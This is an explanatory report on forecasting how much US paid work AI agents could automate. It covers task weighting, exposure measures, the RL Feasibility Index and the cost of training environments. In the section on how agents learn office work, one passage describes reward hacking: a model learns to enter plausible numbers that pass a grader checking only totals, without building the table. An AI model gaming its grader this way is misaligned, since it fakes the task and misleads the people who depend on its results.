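# Forecasting how much work AI agents can automate in the next few years

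## What the estimates measure and what goes into them

Forecasts of AI automation estimate how much of today's paid work could pass from people to AI systems within a set period. For example, a simple forecast might estimate what fraction of paid work in the United States AI agents could do by the end of 2028. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a piece of work over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. Forecasts about agents usually look between one and about five years ahead. Economists, consultancies and AI companies publish such forecasts, and most start by breaking occupations down into tasks, which are single activities such as "reconcile invoices", and judging each task separately.

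Published estimates differ widely. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good deal of it arises because researchers mean different things by work that AI "could" automate. In *Agents, robots, and us*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate the share of US work hours that existing technology could in theory automate. They include technology that has worked only in a laboratory, and they warn that the figure is not a forecast of job losses. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, computes how much of each occupation's work already appears in records of what people use Claude for. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) ask which visual inspection tasks would cost less to do with a computer-vision system than with the workers who now do them.

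The estimates also use different units. Yee and colleagues count hours, while Svanberg and colleagues count wages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counted the job tasks that people can do remotely, because it reasoned that remote work is the part of the economy most open to automation by software. It got a different answer when it counted whole occupations.

### Three shares

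It helps to distinguish three quantities. The capable share is the fraction of work that agents can do to an acceptable standard, whatever the cost. The cost-effective share is the fraction they can do at a lower total cost than people can. The adopted share is the fraction that employers have handed over to agents.

In invoice processing, an accounts payable clerk reads the details off each supplier's invoice, checks them against the purchase order and the contract, confirms that the invoice hasn't already been paid, and releases the money. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists much the same steps among the functions of an automated accounts payable department. Suppose, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, that 1,000 firms each pay clerks $80,000 a year for this work.

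If an agent gets invoices right as often as the clerks do by the end of 2028, the capable share of this work will be 100%, even if the agent costs $50 an invoice.

Suppose next that the agent costs each firm $20,000 a year to run, saving the firm $60,000 a year, but that teaching the agent the work first costs $3 million. A firm that paid this alone would need 50 years to recover the money, and the cost-effective share would be zero. A supplier that sells the same agent to all 1,000 firms needs only $3,000 from each to cover it, and the cost-effective share is 100%.

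Suppose, finally, that 250 of the firms have switched by the date, so the adopted share is 25%. Some of the other firms have auditors who want a human signature on every payment, some run old accounting software that the agent cannot connect to, and some have not got round to switching. Forecasts of "all of it", "none of it" and "a quarter of it" can therefore all be correct for the same work in the same year.

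Each share normally lies inside the one before it, although an employer can switch to agents at a loss, or before the agents are good enough. Anthropic lists legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking as reasons why use lags behind ability. Its example is authorising drug refills, which a language model could plainly speed up but which Anthropic had never observed Claude doing. Anthropic's own measure is close to the adopted share but not identical to it. It omits employers' use of other companies' models, and a firm may use Claude heavily for a task while still paying the same people to do it.

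All three shares also depend on how partly automated work tasks are counted. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models automation as a choice between none, partial and full, because moving a system from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than making it good. In the invoice office, the agent might handle the clean invoices and pass the disputed ones to a clerk. An estimator can count the fraction of the clerk's time saved, or count the work task only when the agent does all of it. The second rule gives a lower number, and authors do not always say which one they use.

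Many of the best-known figures measure exposure, which is looser than any of the three shares. Exposure rates how far AI could help with or perform a work task, regardless of cost or date. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) describes the most widely cited version, in which a task counts as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes at the same quality. An exposed task can still need a person for the remaining time. Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead rate how feasible it would be to train a model to do each task. This is more useful for a forecast, because an agent that cannot do a task today may be able to do it in two years if somebody trains it.

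### How agents learn office work

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to other software and running it in a loop. The model receives an instruction and a view of some files or a screen, then writes out an action, such as opening a document or entering a formula. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model writes its next action based on that result. The loop ends when the model signals that the work is finished or time runs out.

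A model learns a lot about bookkeeping from the text it first trains on, but it doesn't practice bookkeeping until reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training material, explain that if every attempt gets the same score, the training program has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to be hard but not hopeless, and some interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

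In one of their examples, a developer builds a working imitation of Excel as the training environment, the simulated workplace in which the model practises. A training task is one exercise in that environment, and it consists of an instruction and a grader. Here the instruction is to make a summary table of revenue by region from a sheet of raw data, and the grader is a program that compares the model's table with a reference answer. The same imitation of Excel can be used for hundreds of other tasks, while programming environments more often hold just one.

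Much office work has no single right answer, so graders for it are more elaborate. The AllSpark Team's *Skill2Env* (2026), a system that generates training tasks automatically, gives each task a list of checks with weights that add up to 1. Code performs the checks it can, a second language model judges the rest and may give partial credit, and the score is the weighted average. Suppose the spreadsheet exercise gives correct totals a weight of 0.6, the layout 0.2 and a short written comment 0.2. An attempt with the right totals and layout and half credit for the comment scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9.

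A grader can only reward what it checks, so if it checks only the totals, a model may learn to enter plausible numbers without building the table. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed said resistance to it was the most important mark of quality.

A simulated workplace for invoice processing has to contain more than one for spreadsheet work. In ERP-Bench, a collection of tasks in *Anchor* (2026), each task runs in its own fresh copy of Odoo, a real business-software package. Each copy holds customers, suppliers, price lists, purchase orders and invoices, and the agent works on the same records that a back-office employee would. ERP-Bench is designed to test agents, but developers can build environments the same way to train them. Realistic workplaces also contain clutter. Epoch AI notes that the environments in another test, APEX-Agents, typically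 include many files irrelevant to the task.

A work task is much larger than a training task. To learn the work task "reconcile invoices", a model might need hundreds of training tasks, such as handling an invoice that arrives twice, a price that doesn't match the purchase order, or a delivery that is one crate short. An environment package is all the environments, training tasks and training compute used to teach an agent one work task. People in the industry use these terms loosely. "Environment" can mean a single exercise or a whole collection, so a price "per environment" is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

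### Fixed cost and running cost

The environment package is a fixed cost that someone must pay once, before the agent can do the work task, and it is the same whether the agent then handles ten invoices or ten million. The running cost comes with each use and includes computing, failed attempts and human checking. Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, gives the example of tax returns. Filing one is a variable cost, which people and businesses pay millions of times, while teaching a model to file them is a fixed cost. Foody runs Mercor, which sells training data and environments, so he has an interest in AI labs accepting this view, but the distinction is sound. His further claim, that one can apply the encoded knowledge an unlimited number of times, is too strong. Tax rules change, and Svanberg and colleagues include maintenance and regular retraining in their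 costs because a system's accuracy declines as the world diverges from its training data.

AI systems have fixed costs, so automating a task is more worthwhile at larger scale. Svanberg and colleagues illustrate this with a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system that did all the checking would save the bakery some $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. They define the minimum viable scale as the size at which such a system's average cost falls to that of the equivalent labour. One bakery is well below this scale, though a supplier to every bakery in the country might reach it. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the effect of scale in a general theory of automation, in which the choice between AI and labour for a task depends on production volume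 as well as the cost of each additional unit.

For AI agents, the fixed cost ranges from a few hundred dollars for a simple training task to around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex application, and the supplier has to recover it from the employers who use the result. Not every work task needs its own training package, because training on some tasks can improve a model on others. This effect is called transfer, and the more of it there is, the less the fixed cost matters.

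A short forecast period works in the opposite direction, because it leaves fewer years to recover the cost of a package. If a package costs F, and building and training take b years of a T-year period, the agent works for T − b years and the package adds F ÷ (T − b) to the cost of each. In a five-year period, a $6 million package that takes a year to build adds $1.5 million to each of the agent's four working years. In a two-year period, the agent works for only one year, and the package adds the full $6 million to that year's cost. Shortening the period by 60% therefore quadruples the yearly cost of the package, while the running cost per invoice stays the same.

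The payback period and the forecast date are separate choices, because an AI company can continue to recover its investment after the forecast date. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a system stays in use for five years. A company that made the same assumption could build a package in 2027, expect to recover the money by 2032, and have agents doing the work by the end of 2028. But a developer has good reason to doubt the savings expected in later years, since the next generation of models may do the same work without the package, or a competitor may sell the same ability for less. How many years of savings to count is therefore a judgement, and an estimate that doesn't state the number is hard to check.

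### The inputs, in order

The capable share requires a list of work, weights, a judgement of ability and a date. For the cost-effective share an estimator adds the two kinds of cost, and for the adopted share a view of how employers behave. In working order:

1. A list of the work. The usual source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the work tasks that make them up. Work tasks serve better than occupations because, as Epoch AI argues, automation rarely makes a whole occupation obsolete at once.
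2. Weights, in hours or in wages. A work task that fills half the week should not count the same as one that comes up every quarter.
3. A judgement of ability: whether agents can do each work task to an acceptable standard, or could do so by the date if somebody paid for the training.
4. The running cost, to set against what people cost for the same work.
5. The environment cost, together with the number of employers who will share it. With the running cost, this determines the break-even wage bill, the smallest yearly wage bill at which a package repays its cost within the chosen period.
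6. Adoption: how many of the employers who would gain from an agent will have one in use. Yee and colleagues name policy choices, labour costs, implementation expenses and development time among the things that decide this.
7. A date. Tomei and Klein Teeselink say of their own index that it shows where RL can be used, while labour costs and investment determine when. Ability, prices and adoption all have to refer to the same date, and it is an easy mistake to set the abilities expected in 2029 against the prices of today.

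## Counting the work: task lists and weights

O\*NET is the usual source for a list of work tasks, with an average of about 20 per occupation. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of how AI might affect work and found that 16 used O\*NET data.

Each task is a short statement. A survey researcher's tasks include consulting clients about what a survey needs, monitoring its progress, and summarising the results in tables and graphs. Some statements cover much more work than others. One of the survey researcher's tasks, "Support, plan, and coordinate operations for single or multiple surveys", covers much of the job and overlaps with several others.

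In version 30.0 of the database, O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,797 entries, but only 17,951 of them have ratings in *Task Ratings*, so anyone who weights tasks by their ratings has to leave out about 850. The total usually given for this version, 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations, counts only the rated tasks, and Tomei and Klein Teeselink use these figures too. In version 31.0, *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries.

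The ratings cover importance, relevance to the occupation and frequency. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. All other tasks are "supplemental".

### What the list leaves out

O*NET does not record how long a task takes. The nearest substitute is its frequency rating, which has seven levels in O*NET's *Task Categories*, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Frequency is a poor guide to time. A clerk might glance at an inbox every hour and spend two full days each month closing the books. Checking the inbox would get the top rating, while closing the books would be rated near the bottom even though it may well take more time over the year.

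An estimator can calculate the yearly hours spent on each task by guessing how long it takes and multiplying by how many times a year it comes up. If the estimates for an occupation add up to 2,500 hours a year but people in it work 2,000, the estimator can cut each one by a fifth to match. According to Putka and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers have done something similar, combining O*NET's frequency ratings with time estimates from earlier productivity research.

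Task lists omit some of what people do at work, so scaling the task weights to total 100% gives the listed tasks too large a share. Putka and colleagues point out that psychologists who study job performance also count "contextual" behaviour, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind. They expect AI to affect this behaviour less than it affects tasks, and they suspect that existing research overstates AI's reach by ignoring it. Suppose the listed tasks fill 85% of the week and agents can do half of them. If agents can do none of the unlisted work, they can do 42.5% of the week's work, not 50%.

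New tasks reach the list slowly. O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* explains that workers who answer the survey can write in tasks they think are missing, and that O*NET reviews these and proposes additions for future rounds. Workers may therefore be checking agents' output for some time before the list includes that task. This delay is tolerable in a forecast about today's paid work, but it matters much more in a forecast of employment, because new tasks may keep people busy after agents take over the old ones.

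### Choosing the weights

An estimator needs weights both for the tasks within an occupation and for the occupations themselves. Without occupation weights, a rare occupation counts as much as a common one with the same number of tasks. Estimators usually weight occupations using employment and wage figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Researchers weight the tasks within an occupation in several ways. Some researchers covered in the review by Putka and colleagues use the plain fraction of tasks. The widely cited exposure study by Eloundou and colleagues counts core tasks double. Tomei and Klein Teeselink divide each task's importance rating by the sum of the ratings in its occupation. Anthropic's researchers weight tasks by their share of the worker's time.

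An invented occupation, accounts officer, shows how much the choice of weights matters. In every 40 hours of the occupation's work, junior officers spend 28 hours reconciling invoices at $20 an hour, senior officers spend 8 hours settling disputes with suppliers at $40, and section heads spend 4 hours forecasting cash needs at $60. The three tasks have importance ratings of 3, 4 and 5, respectively. The table gives the capable share if agents can do only the reconciling, and if they can do only the forecasting.

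| Weight | Agents can only reconcile invoices | Agents can only forecast cash needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Rated importance | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% | 5 ÷ 12 = 42% |
| Hours | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |
| Wages | $560 ÷ $1,120 = 50% | $240 ÷ $1,120 = 21% |

Every row assumes the same agent capabilities, yet the first answer ranges from 25% to 70% depending on the weight. No weight gives the highest figure in both cases, since importance gives the lowest in the first and the highest in the second.

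Importance is the weakest of the four as a measure of how much work there is. Handling an engine failure is among a pilot's most important tasks, but it takes almost none of their working time. Core tasks also all score between 3 and 5, so one can weigh at most 1.67 times as much as another, while the hours spent on them may differ twentyfold. Importance weights therefore tend to give results close to a plain count of tasks, though they look more precise.

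Weighting tasks by hours suits the capable share, which measures how much of people's work agents could do, while weighting by wages suits the cost-effective share, because wages are what an employer saves. With public data, the two weightings usually give the same result within an occupation, because the wage figures cover the whole occupation and don't separate a junior officer's pay from a section head's. The results differ when the estimator adds up occupations with different pay.

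### Counts of computer-based work

Remote work is the most open to software agents, and two well-known counts of it give similar figures, although the first counts jobs and the second counts tasks. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that 37% of US jobs, which pay 46% of US wages, can be done entirely at home. Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, checked a small random sample by hand, and found that 34% of tasks can be done remotely.

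The resemblance disappears when Epoch AI applies its labels to whole occupations.

| Source | What it counts | Share remote |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | Wages | 46% |
| Epoch AI | Tasks | 34% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose 3 most important tasks are all remote | 18% |
| Epoch AI | Occupations whose 5 most important tasks are all remote | 13% |

Part of the difference comes from the weights. Dingel and Neiman classified occupations and weighted each by the number of people in it. Their share of wages is higher than their share of jobs because jobs that people can do at home tend to pay better. Epoch AI's percentages are shares of a list of tasks, without weights for how many people do each one.

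The tests also differ. Dingel and Neiman used survey answers about working conditions and ruled out an occupation if, for example, most respondents worked outdoors every day or the average respondent used email less than once a month. An occupation that passed every test counted as wholly remote, even if a few of its tasks had to be done in person. Epoch AI's rule for occupations is much stricter, because one in-person task among the top five excludes the whole occupation.

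Epoch AI's further explanation is that the two counts had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do at home in a pandemic, when standards changed and doctors saw patients by video. Epoch AI wanted to know which tasks an agent with control of a computer might take over.

Epoch AI's figures also show that remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If each task had a 34% chance of being remote, independently of the others, all of the top five tasks would be remote in about 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵). The actual figure is 13%. This clustering makes it more likely that agents could take over most of some jobs rather than a small part of every job.

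None of these percentages is a capable share. A psychotherapist can work by video, but that doesn't mean an agent can do the work. The percentages can also exclude work that an agent might do, since a hospital clerk may use a computer all day and still have to be in the building. Tomei and Klein Teeselink use a looser screen, which removes only tasks that need a body and leaves 56% of tasks. A third of tasks is a reasonable starting point for forecasting what software agents could do, but the share could be higher.

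### What the Iceberg Index counts

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, starts from skills instead of tasks. It puts the wage value of skills that AI systems can perform at 11.7% of the US total, or about $1.2 trillion, and at 2.2% when it counts only computing and technology jobs.

The index starts from a catalogue of more than 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and workflow software. Researchers used a language model to infer from each tool's description which human skills the tool could perform, and people then reviewed the results. For each occupation, the index combines how important each skill is, how common it is and how far the tools cover it. It then uses employment and wages to convert the result into dollars.

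The index measures how much of workers' paid work overlaps with what AI tools can do, so 11.7% is not the share of workers AI could replace. If tools can perform the document-processing part of a financial analyst's work, the pay for that part counts towards the total, though the firm may still need the analyst for everything else. Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses or the timing of adoption. It also leaves out the price of running the tools, so it does not measure how much work would be cost-effective to automate.

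The figure could overstate or understate what AI can do. Chopra and colleagues count a skill if AI has shown it in at least one setting and assume it carries over to other occupations, so the figure is too high wherever it does not. But they looked at tools already on sale in 2025, not at the best models in laboratories, so the figure leaves out later progress.

The 11.7% figure has less evidence behind it than it seems to. When Chopra and colleagues compared their ranking of US states with records of Claude use, they used the 2.2% measure for technology jobs, not the 11.7% one. They found that 69% of states fell into the same one of three groups in both, where chance alone would give about a third. Putka and colleagues add that they could not tell where the project's list of 32,000 skills came from, because neither of the sources it cites has a list that detailed.

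### Why tasks do not simply add up

All these methods judge each task or skill separately and then add up the results. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that firms give AI several adjoining steps together. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the three middle steps in a chain, and the data scientist checks only the finished report. That check takes the same time however many steps come before it.

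Suppose checking the report takes 30 minutes, and AI gets the analysis and report right 90% of the time. If the data scientist repeats the process until a report passes, the expected checking time is 30 ÷ 0.9, or 33 minutes. Fetching the data takes 20 minutes by hand. AI also gets this right 90% of the time, but checking the data separately would take 25 minutes, so handing over this step alone wouldn't save time. Adding it to the chain lowers the overall success rate to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and raises the expected checking time to 37 minutes, so the data scientist spends 4 more minutes checking but saves 20 minutes of fetching. If AI fetched the right data only half the time, the expected checking time would rise to 67 minutes, and it would be faster for the data scientist to fetch the data by hand.

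Counting task by task therefore underestimates how much work AI can automate when suitable tasks sit next to each other, because the chain also includes neighbouring tasks that would not be suitable alone. It overestimates the amount when suitable tasks are scattered, because each needs its own check. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where research, slides and examples form one block of preparation, with tutoring, where the same activities alternate with a student's questions.

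Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining O*NET tasks with exposure ratings and records of Claude use. They found that people tended to give AI runs of consecutive tasks. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, AI did a smaller share of tasks where the exposed ones were more scattered. Similar tasks in different occupations were also more likely to be done by AI when the tasks next to them were too. This last result is the most persuasive because it compares similar tasks. But O*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they had a GPT model supply it, and errors in that order would affect all three results.

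Steps that stay with people can hold up the rest. If one manager has to approve every payment and can approve 200 a day, an agent that prepares 2,000 a day leaves 1,800 waiting. The quality of the human step also matters more as agents improve the other steps. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains this with economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one weak link reduces the value of everything else. If a job has three steps that each go right 90% of the time, the whole job goes right 73% of the time (0.9³). If agents raise two of the steps to 99%, that rises to 88%. An extra percentage point of reliability in the human step then adds 0.98 points to the whole job's reliability, up from 0.81, so there is more reason to give that step attention.

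In O-ring automation, which Gans developed with Avi Goldfarb, workers spend the time that machines free on their remaining tasks. Suppose agents take over the accounts officers' 28 hours of reconciling, and the office puts 10 of those hours into disputes and forecasting. The office saves 18 of every 40 hours, or 45%, although the capable share by hours is 70%. The O-ring effect lowers the estimate of labour saved but does not change the capable share. It ends abruptly if agents learn the last human step, because workers then have no remaining tasks to spend the freed time on.

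In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned that jobs people can do at home probably depend on jobs they cannot, so the fact that 37% of jobs can be done at home need not mean that 37% of the economy's output can be produced there. Epoch AI thinks the dependence is weak, because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020 when roughly a third of workers went home. It concedes that the fall may have been small because much office work never needed an office.

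Putka and colleagues recommend rating whole jobs as well as single tasks, since adding up task ratings can miss how the tasks depend on each other. An estimator can rate whole jobs by hand for the few largest occupations in a forecast. This involves putting each job's tasks in order, marking the consecutive tasks that an agent could do with one check, and estimating how many of the freed hours the remaining tasks would take up.

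## Judging which tasks agents could be trained to do

After listing and weighting tasks, an estimator has to judge which of them agents can do, or could learn to do by the forecast date. Economists first did this by rating exposure to AI, and many still use a set of ratings from 2023. Newer work rates how feasible it would be to train a model on each task.

### The exposure rubric

The 2023 ratings, which rest on the test of whether a language model could halve a task's time at equal quality, come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task gets one of three labels:

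- E0: a model could not halve the time at equal quality.
- E1: a chatbot could halve the time by itself.
- E2: a model could halve the time, but only if somebody built further software around it.

Eloundou and colleagues turn these labels into three measures. Alpha counts only E1 tasks. Beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, because the extra software takes further investment. Gamma (called zeta in the 2023 version) counts both in full. Suppose an accounts office has three tasks of equal weight. A 2023 chatbot could draft letters to suppliers alone, could reconcile invoices only if connected to the accounting records, and could not count crates in the warehouse. The office is then 33% exposed by alpha, 50% by beta and 67% by gamma.

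The choice of labeler matters even more across the whole O\*NET list. People with experience reviewing OpenAI's models produced one set of labels, and an early version of GPT-4 produced another.

| Measure | Average exposure of tasks, human labels | Average exposure of tasks, GPT-4 labels | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| Beta | 31% | 35% | 19% |
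| Gamma | 47% | 56% | 49% |

None of these figures measures how much work a model would take over. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed whether a model would make a worker faster at it or displace the worker. If the labels are right and all tasks take equally long, gamma's 47% means a model would save at least 23.5% of working time, because it at least halves the time for each exposed task. The real saving could be much larger. In their trial labelling, Eloundou and colleagues found that the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But the raters worked from short written descriptions, mostly without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to.

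Eloundou and colleagues also didn't predict when better models or the extra software would arrive. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes their ratings as a measure of what was technically feasible for a language model in early 2023. An agent that can operate accounting software didn't count as a standalone chatbot then, but it is an ordinary product in 2026.

### What happens when the rater changes

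The original labels may be unreliable, because people and GPT-4 agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a chatbot alone would be enough for a task. They agreed on 81% of tasks, but each marked only about 15% as E1, and two raters who marked that many at random would agree about 75% of the time. The 81% figure implies that both marked the same task as E1 in only about 5% of cases, so GPT-4 picked out roughly a third of the tasks that people had chosen. They agreed more closely on gamma, where their labels had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.22 for alpha.

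*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) repeated the exercise with three newer models, using the same rubric and task descriptions. Agreement between models was as low as 57%, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. According to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Northwestern University's summary of the study, Claude 4.5, for example, rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

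A range that wide affects a forecast more than most of its other assumptions do. Suppose a forecaster expects agents to fully automate half of all exposed work by 2029 and none of the other half. If average exposure is 0.14, agents would automate 7% of all work, and if it is 0.51, they would automate 25.5%. Assuming exposed tasks pay average wages and the total US wage bill is about $10 trillion, that is $700 billion of work a year in the first case and $2.55 trillion in the second. Changing the forecaster's assumption from half to three-quarters would raise the 7% only to 10.5%.

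Headline figures for "high-risk" occupations vary still more, because a modest shift in scores can move many occupations past a fixed threshold. According to Northwestern University, one model rated 3% of occupations high-risk and another rated 51% high-risk. These figures are also easy to misquote. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, gives the 14% and 51% as shares of occupations with high direct exposure, while the working paper's abstract refers to mean exposure.

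Some of the uncertainty comes from tasks that need extra software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the O\*NET tasks with seven open-weight models, and most of the differences between their labels and the 2023 labels were on these tasks. They counted fewer exposed workers with the version of their index calibrated to records of Claude use than with the 2023 scores when they gave these tasks half credit, but more when they gave them none.

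Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit such tasks deserve. That seems right for a measure of exposure today, but someone forecasting for a particular date can replace the arbitrary half credit with an estimate of how much of the missing software will exist by then. Some of it already exists. Mouchel and colleagues' rubric assumes an agent that can browse the web and use standard office software through the worker's account, so some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 now count as E1.

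Averaging several raters' scores helps with part of the problem. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, found that the estimated link between exposure and employment after 2022 differed by a factor of eleven across six exposure measures. They combined five of the measures into one, and their method gives a fairly precise estimate of how employment has moved with exposure across occupations. But the method fixes the average level of exposure by convention, so it can't show whether 14% or 51% is closer to the truth. A forecaster who needs the level has to run the forecast with both figures and report the range, or find a better question to ask about each task.

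### The RL Feasibility Index

Tomei and Klein Teeselink's RL Feasibility Index rates how feasible it would be to build a training environment in which a model could learn a given task. It assumes that training starts from a capable language model, which already has considerable knowledge of law, spreadsheets and so on, and uses methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years. The latest version uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as its main rater.

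The rating model first decides whether a task inherently requires a body. Of the tasks with valid scores, 43.9% do. These get an index of zero and no further rating, because the index covers only environments that exist in software. For each remaining task, the model identifies the main output and predicts what would make training hardest. It then gives the task a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions, and must write a justification before each score.

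| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rare experts who disagree must judge the result | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The task needs live markets or people with real stakes | Developers can copy the setting almost for free | 5.6 |
| Observability | Key information is in people's heads | All the information is in digital form | 5.8 |
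| Variability | Every case is unique | All cases have the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions depend on earlier ones | One step completes the task | 5.4 |
| Feedback | One late, overall verdict | An immediate signal at each step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Complex screens with no scripting | Plain text, code or machine interfaces | 6.6 |
| Output | Nothing to inspect afterwards | A self-contained product to grade | 6.6 |

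The averages cover only the tasks that pass the physical screen. The two lowest averages are for variability and verification, so the most common obstacles are varied cases and results that are hard to check.

The index is the plain average of the eight scores, stretched to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task with 1 on every dimension gets 0, and a task with 10 on every dimension gets 100.

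### Scoring two tasks by hand

The table applies the rubric to reconciling invoices and, for contrast, to writing a strategy memo for a finance director. The scores are illustrative judgements, and another person might reasonably set several of them a point or two higher or lower.

| Dimension | Reconcile invoices | Write a strategy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 8 | 2 |
| Simulability | 8 | 5 |
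| Observability | 7 | 6 |
| Variability | 6 | 3 |
| Decision depth | 6 | 6 |
| Feedback | 8 | 3 |
| Tool access | 6 | 10 |
| Output | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 58 | 44 |

Reconciling invoices scores well on verification because a program can check most of the agent's matches against a known answer, but it loses points because some disputes need judgement. It scores high on simulability because developers can run copies of real accounting software with invented suppliers. Some of the information isn't on the screen, because the clerk sometimes has to ask the warehouse what arrived, and some firms run old software that is awkward for an agent to control. The average is 58 ÷ 8 = 7.25, and the index is (7.25 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100 = 69.

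The memo's average is 44 ÷ 8 = 5.5, and its index is 50. The average index for all tasks that pass the physical screen is 52, so the memo scores close to average even though nobody may know for years whether the strategy was any good.

To score an occupation, Tomei and Klein Teeselink average its tasks' scores, using O\*NET's importance ratings as weights. These weights make almost no difference in practice, as Tomei and Klein Teeselink find a correlation of 0.9995 between occupation scores with and without them. The invented accounts officer's three tasks have importance ratings of 3, 4 and 5. If reconciling invoices scores 69, settling disputes 45 and forecasting cash needs 52, the occupation scores (3 × 69 + 4 × 45 + 5 × 52) ÷ 12 = 54. Weighting by hours would give 62.5, because reconciling takes up 28 of the 40 hours. An estimator who wants a share of working time would therefore need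 to download the task scores and weight them by hours.

### What the index finds

Clerical occupations score highest. In an earlier version, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, data entry keyers had the top score at 71, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders at about 69. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks also score high in the latest version. The average occupation scores 29. Occupations in which every task is physical score lowest, and 47 of the 894 occupations score zero. Dishwashers, stonemasons and paperhangers were among those scoring zero in the earlier version.

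Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the latest ratings with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Each pair of models agreed on the physical screen for about 94% to 95% of tasks. Their scores correlated at about 0.97 for occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 for tasks. The average occupation scored 29.0 with Gemini, 29.3 with GPT and 33.1 with GLM. The highest average was therefore about 1.14 times the lowest, compared with 3.6 times in the replication of the exposure rubric by Yin and colleagues.

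This is a real improvement, but much of it comes from the physical screen. With 43.9% of tasks at zero and the rest averaging 52, whether a task passes the screen accounts for about 80% of the variance in Gemini's task scores. The high correlations are therefore mainly evidence that the models' scores agree on which tasks need a body. They are weaker evidence that the models would rank office tasks in the same order, and that order matters most in a forecast about software agents. The models also used the same rubric, so a mistake in it would affect all their scores in the same way.

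### Why the match with exposure disappears

The index agrees closely with the old exposure ratings largely because of the tasks that fail the physical screen. Across all 894 occupations, its correlation with beta is 0.912. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink remove those tasks and recalculate both measures from the rest, the correlation falls to 0.379.

For example, three manual occupations might score zero on both measures, while three office occupations have beta scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and feasibility scores of 70, 50 and 60. The correlation across all six is 0.90, because both measures separate manual work from office work, but across the office occupations alone it is −0.5. In the real data, too, the two measures mostly agree about which jobs software can't do.

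The choice of measure makes a large difference for the remaining work. The variation that the two measures share, calculated by squaring their correlation, drops from 83% to 14%. A forecaster could use either measure to separate roofing from bookkeeping and get much the same answer, but would have to choose between them to decide whether agents will learn bookkeeping before market research.

The drop doesn't prove that the new index is the better guide. Some of it comes from the exposure ratings. Within the screened tasks, the index's correlation with beta is −0.102 using human labels and 0.379 using GPT-4's. For medical transcriptionists, the human labels give a beta of 0.23 and GPT-4's give 0.87. Removing physical tasks also leaves some manual occupations with only one or two paperwork tasks, yet each counts as much in the correlation as an occupation with twenty office tasks.

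The other two measures help locate the disagreement. After the screen, the correlation with alpha barely changes, from 0.576 to 0.549, while the correlation with gamma falls from 0.888 to 0.005. Tasks that GPT-4 rated as ones a chatbot alone could speed up also tend to suit RL. Gamma assumes that people can build any useful software, which makes nearly all office work look exposed. As a result, 294 of the 847 remaining occupations have the maximum gamma score, so the measure does little to distinguish among them.

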